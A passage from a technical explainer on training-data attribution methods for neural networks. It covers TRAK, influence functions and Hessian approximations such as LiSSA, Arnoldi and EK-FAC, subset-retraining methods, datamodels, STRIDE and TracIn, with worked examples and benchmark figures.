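| Cats and dogs | 0.203, 3 minutes | 0.162, 8 hours | 0.056, 1.7 hours | not listed |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271, 20 minutes | 0.199, 42 hours | 0.056, 1 hour | 0.037, 14 days |
| QNLI | 0.416, 11 hours | 0.344, 122 days | 0.077, 5 hours | 0.114, 13 days |
| ImageNet | 0.188, 2 days | 0.145, 1 year | 0.008, 1.3 hours | 0.037, over 69 days |

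TRAK used between 5 and 100 networks here, and datamodels between 1,000 and 30,000. With even more computing time, datamodels can overtake TRAK. The influence function was at a disadvantage because Park and colleagues applied it only to the last layer, since with more layers the calculation ran out of memory or failed to converge. On QNLI, TRAK restricted to the last layer performed about as well as the influence function. Much of TRAK's lead therefore comes from using the whole network.

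Most of TRAK's compute goes to training the extra networks, followed by computing one gradient per training example for each network. The projected gradients for CIFAR-10 take about 4 gigabytes per network at k = 20,000. Saved copies from different stages of the same training run can replace some of the separate networks. With 100 copies in total, the score on CIFAR-10 was 0.355 when they came from 100 runs and 0.329 when they came from five.

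A score of 0.271 is still low, partly because of noise from random seeds. If Vary and colleagues' noise estimate for a small image classifier applies here, the true correlation is about 0.35. Scores for single examples are less certain than predictions for large subsets. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's scores for single examples had a rank correlation of 0.26 with those of datamodels, even when TRAK used 100 networks. For TracIn and influence functions, the correlation was at most 0.03.

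Tests that remove data gave more encouraging results. TRAK with 100 networks was about as good as datamodels with 50,000 at finding training images whose removal makes a network misclassify a given CIFAR-10 image. Park and colleagues also trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and tried to break its association between a particular image and its caption. Removing the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity between image and caption by 0.36. Closeness in CLIP's own features was a poor substitute for influence in this model, since removing the 400 nearest neighbours lowered the similarity by only 0.11. Removing the pairs selected by TracIn had no significant effect.

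*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) treats the linearisation and the random projection as separate approximations. More computation can make the projection more accurate but can't fix a poor linearisation. Park and colleagues note that a network's features may change quickly early in training and settle down later. TRAK takes its gradients near the end of training, so it models only the later stage and can miss the influence of examples that determined which features the network learned early on.

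## Influence functions in deep networks and the cost of the Hessian

TRAK turns a network into a linear model and corrects for curvature in a small projected space. An influence function applies the same kind of correction to the network itself. The formula is short, but evaluating it takes a lot of computation because it requires inverting the Hessian.

### The derivation

Write L(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i. Suppose that training minimises L(θ) − εℓᵢ(θ). At ε = 0 this is ordinary training, and at ε = 1/n example i has dropped out. Let θ(ε) be the minimum for a given ε. The gradient there is zero:

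∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The first term becomes the Hessian H times the rate at which the parameters move, and the second leaves gᵢ, the gradient of example i's loss. Therefore

dθ/dε = H⁻¹gᵢ.

Following this rate in a straight line from ε = 0 to ε = 1/n changes the parameters by H⁻¹gᵢ/n. Multiplying by the gradient of the query's loss, g_q, gives the estimated change in that loss:

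influence(i, q) ≈ g_qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / n.

The formula contains two straight-line approximations, one for the parameters and one for the query's loss. In the model that predicts the mean of 1, 2 and 6, deleting the 6 changes the prediction by −1.5, but the estimated change is −1. For a query whose true value is 2, g_q is 2, so the estimated influence is −2. The true influence is only −0.75, because the loss flattens as the prediction approaches 2 and rises again beyond it. Both errors become small when n is large.

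### Which premises a deep network breaks

The derivation requires a smooth loss that curves upwards in every direction, so that it has a single minimum. It also requires that training has reached that minimum and that the Hessian has an inverse. Regularised logistic regression meets these conditions.

A deep network's loss is not convex, and training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The Hessian often has no inverse, because a network with more parameters than examples can fit the data in many ways.

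The two-parameter network that predicts abx shows both problems. When it is trained with squared error on the single point x = 1, y = 1, any a and b whose product is 1 fit perfectly. At a = 2 and b = 0.5, the loss has a curvature of 8.5 in one direction and 0 in the other, where a grows as b shrinks. These directions are the Hessian's eigenvectors, and the curvatures are its eigenvalues. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian divides its component along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue, so here it would divide by zero. If training stops early at a = b = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and −0.5. Dividing by the negative eigenvalue reverses the estimated effect in that direction.

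### Damping

Koh and Liang's remedy was damping, which adds a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal and so to every eigenvalue. With λ = 0.1, the eigenvalues 8.5 and 0 become 8.6 and 0.1. Making the eigenvalue of −0.5 positive would require λ above 0.5.

Most later work also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. This approximation treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, as TRAK does, and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and the usual classification loss are, G has no negative eigenvalues, so G + λI is invertible for any positive λ. For the network that stopped early, the eigenvalues of G are 1 and 0.

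Damping also changes what the formula estimates. It is equivalent to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained parameters, which amounts to assuming that retraining would stay close to them. If λ is far larger than every eigenvalue, the score is roughly proportional to g_q·gᵢ, the dot product of the two gradients, which is a simple measure of their similarity. If λ is very small, the flattest directions can dominate the score. Deng and colleagues note that λ is hard to tune without a known correct answer to compare with.

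### Iterative solvers

As in linear regression, computing the Hessian for p parameters takes about np² operations and inverting it takes about p³. For GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, the inversion alone would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 60 years at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Storing the matrix would take about 60 petabytes at four bytes per entry.

An analyst can reduce this work by first computing v = H⁻¹g_q and then taking the dot product of v with each training gradient. This requires solving one linear system per query instead of one per training example.

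Iterative solvers find v without building the matrix. They rely on Hessian-vector products, which multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector with about as much computation as a gradient or somewhat more. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large linear systems, needs a pass over the whole training set at each step, so k steps take on the order of knp operations. LiSSA, which Koh and Liang found more practical, uses small random batches instead. It starts with r = g_q and repeats

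r ← g_q + (I − α(G + λI))r.

The vector αr approaches (G + λI)⁻¹g_q if α times the largest damped eigenvalue is at most 1. In a direction with damped curvature c, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αc. If the steepest direction has 1,000 times the damped curvature of the flattest, the error in the flattest shrinks by at most 0.1% per step. Reducing that error to 1% of its starting size then takes about 4,600 steps. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that accurate results often take thousands of steps. Stopping early underestimates the result in the flat directions, much as stronger damping would.

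Papers often describe the total computation as "order np", which doesn't show the number of steps. According to Deng and colleagues, the figure for LiSSA comes from Koh and Liang's observation that sampling about n examples in total was accurate enough in their experiments. Harder problems need more samples. Almost none of the work can be reused for the next query, so 1,000 queries need 1,000 separate solutions.

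### The Arnoldi method

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, moved most of the curvature work upfront. Their method uses Arnoldi iteration, a procedure from 1951 for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalues:

1. Start with a random vector and multiply it by the Hessian 200 times, estimating each product from a batch of 512 examples.
2. After each multiplication, subtract whatever points along the earlier vectors. This leaves a set of perpendicular directions and a small matrix that describes how the Hessian acts on them.
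3. Compute the small matrix's eigenvalues and keep the largest few in absolute value, for instance 10 or 100.
4. Reduce each gradient to its components along the corresponding eigenvectors. For any pair of gradients, divide the products of matching components by the eigenvalues and add them up.

Repeated multiplication by the Hessian stretches a vector most along the directions of highest curvature, so the procedure finds those first. The method discards the others, even though the inverse Hessian gives the most weight to the directions of lowest curvature. Suppose two gradients each have a component of 1 along each of two directions, one with curvature 10 and the other with curvature 0.1. The exact value of g_qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ is 1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1, but keeping only the direction of higher curvature gives 0.1.

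The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it curious that keeping the flat directions instead of the steep ones worked worse. Schioppa and colleagues suggest this is because training moves the parameters mostly along steep directions, and because any error in the estimated Hessian grows when divided by a small eigenvalue. They also tested a network with only 3,000 parameters, small enough to compute the exact Hessian. With enough directions, Arnoldi was better at detecting mislabelled digits than the exact Hessian was.

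On a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, Arnoldi's upfront work took 353 seconds. Scoring then took 0.2 seconds with 10 directions, against 4,900 seconds for LiSSA with ten steps. Arnoldi was therefore more than 20,000 times faster at scoring, but only about 14 times faster for a single round of scoring with the upfront work included. The test also suited Arnoldi because it measured self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss. Each example is its own query, so LiSSA has to solve a new system for each one.

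The classifier results also show that curvature isn't always worth computing. For finding mislabelled digits, LiSSA had an average precision of 95.0, where 100 means every mislabelled digit ranks above every correct one. Arnoldi scored 84.0 with 10 directions and 92.9 with 100. TracIn, which compares gradients from several stages of training and ignores curvature, scored 98.7 in 42 seconds.

The upfront work took 139 minutes for a translation model and 15 hours for an image model with 300 million parameters, the latter on a four-core TPU, Google's processor for machine learning. Scoring ran at 2.2 million sentence pairs an hour on 16 cores, so a corpus of 100 million would take about 45 hours. Curvature helped more for translation than for images. When Schioppa and colleagues shuffled some of the translations, Arnoldi detected them with an average precision of 47.8, against 31.3 for random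 projection without curvature. Both methods reduced each gradient to ten numbers. Their results on the image model were close.

### Block-factored curvature

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps every direction but simplifies the matrix. A layer that turns M inputs into P outputs has MP weights. For a single input vector, the gradient with respect to the weights is the product of a column of P numbers (the gradient with respect to the outputs) and a row of M numbers (the inputs). The layer's part of the Gauss-Newton matrix has (MP)² entries, or a trillion if M and P are both 1,000.

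The underlying method, K-FAC, makes two approximations. It ignores interactions between layers and treats a layer's inputs as statistically independent of its output gradients. The trillion entries then reduce to two matrices, A for the inputs and S for the output gradients, with a million entries each. To multiply a gradient by the inverse, K-FAC arranges it as a P-by-M matrix V and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹. Inverting A and S takes about two billion operations instead of 10¹⁸.

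EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of A and S but uses actual gradients to measure the curvature along each resulting direction. For example, consider a layer with one input and one output, where the input is 2 and the output gradient is 2 for half the examples, and both are 0 for the rest. The true curvature is the average of their squared product, 16/2 = 8. EK-FAC gets this value, while K-FAC multiplies the two average squares and gets 2 × 2 = 4. Damping only requires adding λ to each measured curvature.

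EK-FAC discards any interaction between layers, and any interaction within a layer that its eigenvectors don't capture. It also needs a lot of memory, storing three times as many numbers as the layer has weights when the layer has equal numbers of inputs and outputs (M = P), and 5.25 times as many when it has four times as many outputs as inputs.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found it about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. They analysed only the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers and embeddings as fixed. For the largest models, they used a further approximation within each layer to save memory.

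Even with faster ways to solve for v, each query still needed a dot product with every training gradient. Computing those gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars. One of their workarounds was to search only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This can miss influential sequences that are related to the query in meaning but share few words with it. Their other workaround was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries at the same time, compressing the query gradients to fit them in memory.

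### Low-rank projection and the storage trade

Storing training gradients in compressed form also avoids recomputing them. A full gradient is as large as the model, and Grosse and colleagues found that loading one from disk took longer than recomputing it. Ordinary random projection makes the stored gradient small, but it requires computing the full gradient and multiplying it by a huge random matrix.

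LoGRA, which Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, avoids both steps. It projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, then multiplies the two results. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, projecting each side to 64 numbers gives a gradient of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The two projection matrices have about half a million entries, whereas a single matrix for the full gradient would have 69 billion. LoGRA then estimates and inverts the curvature in the small space. It discards the part of the gradient outside that space, along with interactions between layers. With random projections, it also loses curvature that links the retained directions to the rest. Another version uses the directions in which the inputs and output gradients vary most instead of random ones, which fits the space to an approximate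 Hessian.

For services that answer many queries, Deng and colleagues recommend multiplying each training gradient by the inverse curvature once, storing the compressed result, and taking dot products when a query arrives. Storing 4,096 two-byte numbers per example takes about 8.2 terabytes for a billion examples. Each query requires computing one gradient and searching the stored vectors. A modern processor can do the search's roughly four trillion multiplications in seconds. Reading 8.2 terabytes at 10 gigabytes per second takes 14 minutes, but queries that arrive together can share a single read.

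The 8.2 terabytes are enough to store 4,096 numbers per example for the whole model. Projecting each layer to 4,096 numbers takes far more space. For a billion examples, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 168 suitable layers would need about 1.4 petabytes, and one with 110 billion parameters and 560 such layers would need 4.6 petabytes.

### Speed and memory in 2026

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed their library of the same name against Bergson, LogIX (from LoGRA's developers) and Kronfluence (an implementation of EK-FAC) on Qwen models. Each library ran on four Nvidia H200 processors with 141 gigabytes of memory apiece and scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each. The table gives sequences per second with EK-FAC, including the time to estimate the curvature.

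| Parameters | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Kronfluence | Bergson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 49.9 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 24.2 | out of memory | 0.5 |
| 32 billion | 16.1 | 6.9 | out of memory | out of memory |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

Processing one sequence at a time, EK-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model used 28.5 gigabytes of memory in dattri-LLM. In Bergson, it used about 440 gigabytes, spread over four processors. The 110-billion-parameter model needed about 476 gigabytes in dattri-LLM.

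Much of the gap comes from compression. dattri-LLM and LogIX projected each side of a layer to 64 numbers before estimating curvature, while Kronfluence and Bergson worked with full-size matrices. Because there were only 512 sequences to score, the upfront work on those matrices also took up most of the measured time. For plain gradient similarity, which needs no curvature, Bergson processed 4.9 sequences per second on the 110-billion-parameter model, compared with 6.9 for dattri-LLM.

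A fairer comparison ran full-size EK-FAC on a model with 410 million parameters, using 1,024 training sequences and a single smaller processor. dattri-LLM took 223 seconds for one query and 230 for sixteen, Bergson took 278 and 461, and Kronfluence took 347 and 360. Each extra query in dattri-LLM therefore added about half a second, so nearly all the computation was shared between queries.

These speeds are still low for a pretraining corpus. At the rates in the table, dattri-LLM would take about 138 days to score a billion sequences on four H200s for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 5.7 years for the largest. A long run could be somewhat faster per sequence because the upfront work would be spread over more sequences.

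Liu and colleagues also checked the scores by retraining. They trained three pretrained language models for 16 more steps on 512 short sequences, then repeated this 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. They compared the scores with the changes in loss on 64 other sequences. Full-size EK-FAC had an average rank correlation of 0.66 for GPT-2, 0.43 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.40 for OLMo-3, which has 7 billion parameters. The correlations for the compressed version were 0.70, 0.42 and 0.30. For OLMo-3, compression cut the time for all 64 queries from 57 minutes to 2 minutes, so the lower accuracy may be acceptable when there are many queries.

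### Five differences from retraining

Better solvers help only if the formula itself is close to the effect of retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues split the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap.** Leave-one-out retraining starts from the original initial parameters, but the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones. In a non-convex model, the two can end at different minima.
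- **Proximity gap.** Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, further training would change the model even with no example missing.
- **Linearisation error.** The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
- **Solver error.** LiSSA and similar methods only approximate the inverse.

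They deleted 20 training examples one at a time and measured how much each part changed the model's outputs. All five parts were small in regularised logistic regression. In neural networks, including image classifiers and a small language model, the three gaps were much larger than the two errors. Stronger damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing more examples sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap.

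### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function. Let θ* be the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged. The response to deleting example i is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ)/n + (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖².

Dⱼ measures how far the prediction for example j has moved from the trained model's prediction. For squared error, it is the squared difference between the two. The formula raises the loss on example i while keeping the other predictions and the parameters close to their original values. Without the middle term, θ* would already be the minimum, so early stopping is no longer a problem.

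Suppose that training on 1, 2 and 6 stops at θ = 2.5 instead of the optimum, 3. Continuing to train without the 6 moves θ to 1.5, a change of −1. Removing the 6 contributes −1.5 to this change, and finishing the training contributes +0.5. With no damping, the proximal Bregman response is calculated as if 2.5 were the optimum, and it moves θ to 0.75, a change of −1.75. The influence function estimates a change of −1.17. The difference between −1.75 and −1.17 is the linearisation error, which would almost vanish with thousands of examples.

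Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three calculated effects of deleting an image from a digit-recognition dataset. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
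| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions per network, chance could shift a weak correlation by 0.2 or more. The pattern is still clear, since every estimate correlates more strongly with the proximal Bregman response than with either kind of retraining.

*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for this response. That is true for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight. Using the formula to estimate the effect of deleting the example introduces linearisation error, and approximating it with EK-FAC or projection adds further error.

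### Whether the different question is the right one

Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal Bregman response is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. They also argue that retraining isn't an ideal standard when training stopped early, because it mixes the effect of a missing example with the effect of training for longer.

Many users, however, want to know what retraining would produce. A developer who plans to remove a set of documents and train again needs to know what the new model will do. Someone asking whether a model would have made a false claim without a particular source is also asking about a training run that never included it. A close match with the proximal Bregman response shows that the approximation works as intended, but not that it predicts the result of retraining.

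Grosse and colleagues accept part of this objection. Because the proximal Bregman response stays close to the trained parameters, they expect influence functions to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits or reorganisation of the model's internal representations. They tested EK-FAC against this response and left open how well the response captures what people want to know about training. Deng and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a method's scores still approximate leave-one-out influence after it has projected the gradients and simplified the curvature.

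The accuracy of influence estimates seems to depend on how far training moves the parameters. Bae and colleagues trained networks from random parameters for hundreds of passes over the data, and the influence estimates had almost no correlation with the results of retraining from the start. Liu and colleagues trained pretrained models for only 16 more steps and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.70. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but influence functions are easier to defend for a short round of fine-tuning than for a whole pretraining run.

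## Retraining on subsets and retracing the training run

An influence function uses only a network's final parameters and assumes that they minimize a convex loss, which is rarely true. Some methods avoid this assumption by training many more models on random subsets of the data and comparing the results. Others retrace the original training run to calculate what each example contributed along the way.

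### Influence from random subsets

Leave-one-out retraining takes so many runs because each new model provides information about only one example. Feldman and Zhang train every model on a random subset instead, so that each one provides information about all n examples. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training data, each with m of the n examples.
2. Train one model on each subset and run it on the query.
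3. For each training example i, separate the models that had i in their subset from those that did not.
4. Subtract the average loss of the models with i from the average loss of the models without it.

(Feldman and Zhang's own version uses correct predictions instead of the loss.)

For example, the model that predicts the mean of 1, 2 and 6 can be retrained on each pair of values and tested on a query whose true value is 2. The loss is 0.25 after training on 1 and 2, 2.25 after training on 1 and 6, and 4 after training on 2 and 6. The score of the value 6 is the loss without it minus the mean loss with it, or 0.25 − (2.25 + 4)/2 = −2.875. The scores of 1 and 2 are +2.75 and +0.125. The leave-one-out influences are −0.75 for 6, +3 for 1 and +1.25 for 2. They differ from the subset scores because the subset scores measure each example's effect in a smaller training set.

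Larger subsets reduce this difference, but then fewer models leave out any given example. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% of the data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, networks trained on 70% of the images reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for a network trained on all of them. The scores therefore describe a slightly weaker model than the one trained on all the data.

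Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained with a given example and 1,200 without it. A prediction that is either right or wrong has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of each score is at most 0.5 × √(1/2,800 + 1/1,200), or about 0.017. Feldman and Zhang prove a larger bound of about 0.035, which is still far below 0.1, an error that would take millions of leave-one-out runs to reach. The required number of models depends on the desired error, not on the number of training examples, n.

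The survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd gives the size of the training set in this ImageNet experiment as more than 14 million images, which seems to be a mistake. Feldman and Zhang report that 1,462 test images made up 2.92% of their test set, so the test set had about 50,000 images. That matches the standard ImageNet benchmark, which has about 1.28 million training images, while 14 million is the size of the whole ImageNet database. With 1.28 million training images, leave-one-out retraining would need about 640 times as many models as the 2,000 in this experiment, at one run per example.

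Retraining on subsets still takes a lot of computation. According to the *Supplemental Material for “What Neural Networks Memorize and Why”*, each pass over the ImageNet data took half an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors, and each model needed 100 passes. Training 2,000 models would take one such machine more than 11 years. The 4,000 CIFAR-100 models would take a single processor nearly two years.

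Once the models are trained and saved, a query needs only one forward pass through each, so the initial training compute can be spread over any number of queries. The scores are averages over seeds and subsets, so they describe the training procedure rather than one trained model.

Large scores were fairly reproducible. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a training image raised the chance of a correct prediction on a test image by at least 0.15. Two separate batches of 2,000 CIFAR-100 models each produced 1,095 and 1,062 such pairs, and about 82% of each list appeared in the other. With all 4,000 models, they found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images. Retraining without the training images in those pairs lowered accuracy on these test images from 72% to 45%, while overall accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. Scores above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs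 taken in the same session.

Group influence is harder to estimate from random subsets. A random 70% subset leaves out all ten members of a group with a probability of about 0.3¹⁰, or six in a million, so almost certainly none of 4,000 models will have been trained without the whole group. The analyst has to add up individual scores or design the subsets around the group.

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) describes a version of the estimator for language models that uses the loss on a text instead of classification accuracy. It warns against looking only at a text's influence on itself, a common measure of memorisation, because near-duplicates can share that influence.

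Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut in which they trained one network on all the data, kept its features, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than full retraining. Full retraining found 18,099 training images whose influence on the prediction of their own label exceeded 0.25, but the shortcut found only 38. Most of the high-influence pairs that the shortcut found showed no visual similarity. The network had already learned its features from all the examples, so leaving some out when retraining the last layer had little effect.

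### Datamodels

Comparing two averages treats the effects of all the other examples in a subset as noise. A regression can account for them. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a linear function that predicts a network's output on a query from the list of examples in its training set:

predicted output = w₀ + sum of wᵢ over the examples in the subset.

The regression's only inputs are n zeros and ones that record which training examples were present. The output is the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive weight wᵢ therefore means that example i helps. Ilyas and colleagues find the weights by minimising the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets many weights to zero.

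The penalty matters because each regression must estimate 50,000 weights, one for each CIFAR-10 training image, from noisy outputs. A datamodel fitted without the penalty to 300,000 trained networks was less accurate than one fitted with a well-chosen penalty to 10,000 networks.

They trained those 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds on one A100 processor, so a machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 a day and finish in about a week. They also trained networks on subsets of other sizes and on satellite photographs, for a total of about four million.

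Ilyas and colleagues used the same pool of networks for every query. They fitted a separate regression for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so the pool amounted to five trainings per image. A new query requires a forward pass through every network and another regression. Like Feldman and Zhang's scores, the regression weights describe the average result of a training procedure.

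On new random halves of the data, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins. This figure isn't comparable with the linear datamodeling scores of 0.1 to 0.6 in most other work. Ilyas and colleagues averaged the true margin over 100 networks per subset, which removes most of the noise from random seeds. They also pooled all the test images, so part of the correlation arises because some images are easier than others, though the relationship also held for individual images.

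In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set. They chose some groups by the largest datamodel weights for a query, and others by different influence methods or by similarity to the query. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite photographs. Pooling groups of different sizes raises the correlation here too, since larger groups tend to have larger effects. But the training sets in this test were very different from those used to fit the datamodels, which were random subsets with half of the images for CIFAR-10 and three quarters for the satellite photographs.

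The weights also made it possible to find small groups of training images with a large effect. For a fifth of the 300 test images examined, removing fewer than 40 specific training images was enough to make networks misclassify the test image on average. The best competing method required more than 600 removals to do this for the same share of test images. Retraining confirmed over 90% of the datamodels' estimates.

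### Turn-over dropout

Turn-over dropout uses a single network to compare the results of training with and without a given example. It builds on dropout, a common technique that switches off a random part of a network at each training step. Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, give each training example its own fixed random mask, which switches off the same half of the units whenever that example comes up, so the example trains only the other half.

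To estimate the example's influence, they run the query through each half and subtract:

influence(i, q) ≈ loss of the half that i never trained − loss of the half that i trained.

A random seed can regenerate each mask, so the masks don't need to be stored. The method requires one training run, then two forward passes per training example for each query. Kobayashi and colleagues scored 10,000 training examples for one query to a BERT language model in 35 seconds, and they cite about 10 minutes for an influence function on the same task.

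Because training has to use these masks from the start, the method can't analyse an existing model. The masks can also reduce accuracy. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained small added modules inside BERT on 5,000 film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 88.3%, though with 20,000 reviews it barely changed. For an image classifier, they applied the masks only after the eleventh layer. Accuracy still fell from 92.0% to 86.2%, and adding ordinary dropout raised it to 91.3%. The first eleven layers learned from every image, so every image had some influence on both halves of the network.

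The estimate concerns one trained network, but it is noisy because it compares two halves of that network, which have different weights and would give somewhat different predictions even if the example had no effect. The evidence that the scores are useful is mostly indirect. Kobayashi and colleagues removed the 1% of film reviews scored as most harmful for classifying electronics reviews, and retrained. Accuracy on electronics reviews rose from 77.0% to 78.3%, while removing a random 1% gave 76.8%.

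### STRIDE

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) try to imitate subset training without changing the model's parameters. They freeze a trained language model and learn a small correction to its outputs for each of K random subsets of the data. The corrections depend on the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute from a text.

STRIDE trains each subset's correction to improve predictions on that subset's texts while leaving predictions on other texts roughly unchanged. The training also aims to make the effects of all K corrections come close to a sum of contributions from individual examples. For a query, STRIDE applies each correction in turn and records the change in loss. It then divides those K changes among the training examples by fitting a regression with the same kind of penalty that a datamodel uses.

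The number of subsets, K, can be much smaller than the number of training examples, n, if few examples matter for any one query. A theorem from compressed sensing, the study of recovering mostly-zero signals from few measurements, shows that K has to grow only with k × ln(n/k), where k is the number of examples that matter. With 11.4 million training examples and k = 50, that expression is about 617. Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets.

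They tested STRIDE on four language models they had pretrained themselves, comparing its predictions with the results of models trained on 256 subsets. They used these retrained models only for this check.

| Parameters | STRIDE | AirRep | LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 million | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 537 million | 0.179 | 0.159 | 0.127 |
| 897 million | 0.160 | 0.144 | 0.114 |
| 1.38 billion | 0.167 | not feasible | 0.114 |

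For the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one H100 processor, compared with estimates of 52 hours for LoGRA and 116 for AirRep, which scores examples with a text encoder trained for data attribution. Judged by linear datamodeling scores averaged over 500 queries, STRIDE did better than AirRep on two of four fine-tuning datasets and worse on the other two.

STRIDE scored highest on pretraining, but its correlation of 0.17 is low. Dagli and colleagues describe its corrections as grounded in the effects of retraining, but the training objective contains no results from retrained models. It rewards a correction for improving predictions on a subset, which is closer to training the model further on those texts than to leaving them out. STRIDE works from one frozen model and reuses the learned corrections for all later queries.

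### TracIn

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the original training run instead of new ones. In its exact form, each training step uses a single example. The query's loss changes a little at each step, and TracIn credits the change to the example used:

influence(i, q) = sum, over the steps that used i, of (query loss before the step − query loss after it).

The scores of all examples add up exactly to the total drop in the query's loss during training. This definition of influence differs from leave-one-out because no example is removed.

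Suppose the one-parameter model starts at θ = 0 and trains on 6, 2 and 1 in that order, with a learning rate of 0.25. Each step moves θ halfway to the training value, so θ becomes 3, then 2.5, then 1.75. For the query with true value 2, the loss falls from 4 to 1, then to 0.25 and 0.0625. The first step lowers the loss by 3, so the value 6 gets a score of +3, the largest of the three. If the order is 1, 2, 6 instead, the value 6 moves θ from 1.25 to 3.625 and gets a score of −2.08. The exact form of TracIn therefore measures influence in one particular run, and its scores depend on that run's data order.

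Real training steps use batches of many examples, so the change in loss has to be divided among them. A first-order approximation does this:

influence(i, q) ≈ Σₜ (ηₜ/b) × gᵢ·g_q,

where the sum runs over the steps with i in the batch, ηₜ is the learning rate, b is the batch size, and both gradients come from the parameters just before the step. In the example, the value 6 has gradient −12 at θ = 0 and the query has gradient −4, so the formula gives 0.25 × 48 = +12 instead of +3. The step is far too large for a straight-line approximation. Realistic learning rates make this error smaller.

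Most people use the checkpoint version, which saves the parameters at C points during training and scores every training example at each one:

influence(i, q) ≈ Σ_c η_c × gᵢ·g_q.

The checkpoint version ignores which batch an example was in, so identical copies get identical scores. In the exact version, their scores can differ by orders of magnitude. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore describe the checkpoint version as closer to an average over training runs, although the checkpoints usually come from one run. They report in their survey that Pruthi and colleagues got better results from a few checkpoints taken while the query's loss was changing quickly than from more checkpoints taken at regular intervals.

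With C checkpoints, n examples and p parameters, a query takes about Cnp operations, plus the work of computing the gradients. The analyst can compute each training gradient once and store a projected version for later queries. For GPT-2 small with 232,585 training sequences and ten checkpoints, a query without stored gradients requires computing 2.3 million gradients. Storing each gradient as a projection of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes 19 gigabytes. Each query then needs only ten new gradients and their dot products with the stored projections.

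TracIn needs no Hessian and doesn't require training to have converged. It can also show at what point in training an example mattered, even if the example's gradient has become tiny by the end. But the formula assumes plain gradient descent, while most large networks are trained with more complicated optimisers such as Adam.

A dot product can also be large because one of the gradients is long. Examples with a high loss have long gradients, so mislabelled or unusual examples often appear influential for every query. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest dividing each gradient by its length, so that the dot product depends only on how well the directions agree. They report that this improves rankings, though the results no longer estimate a change in loss.

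### Data Shapley within one run

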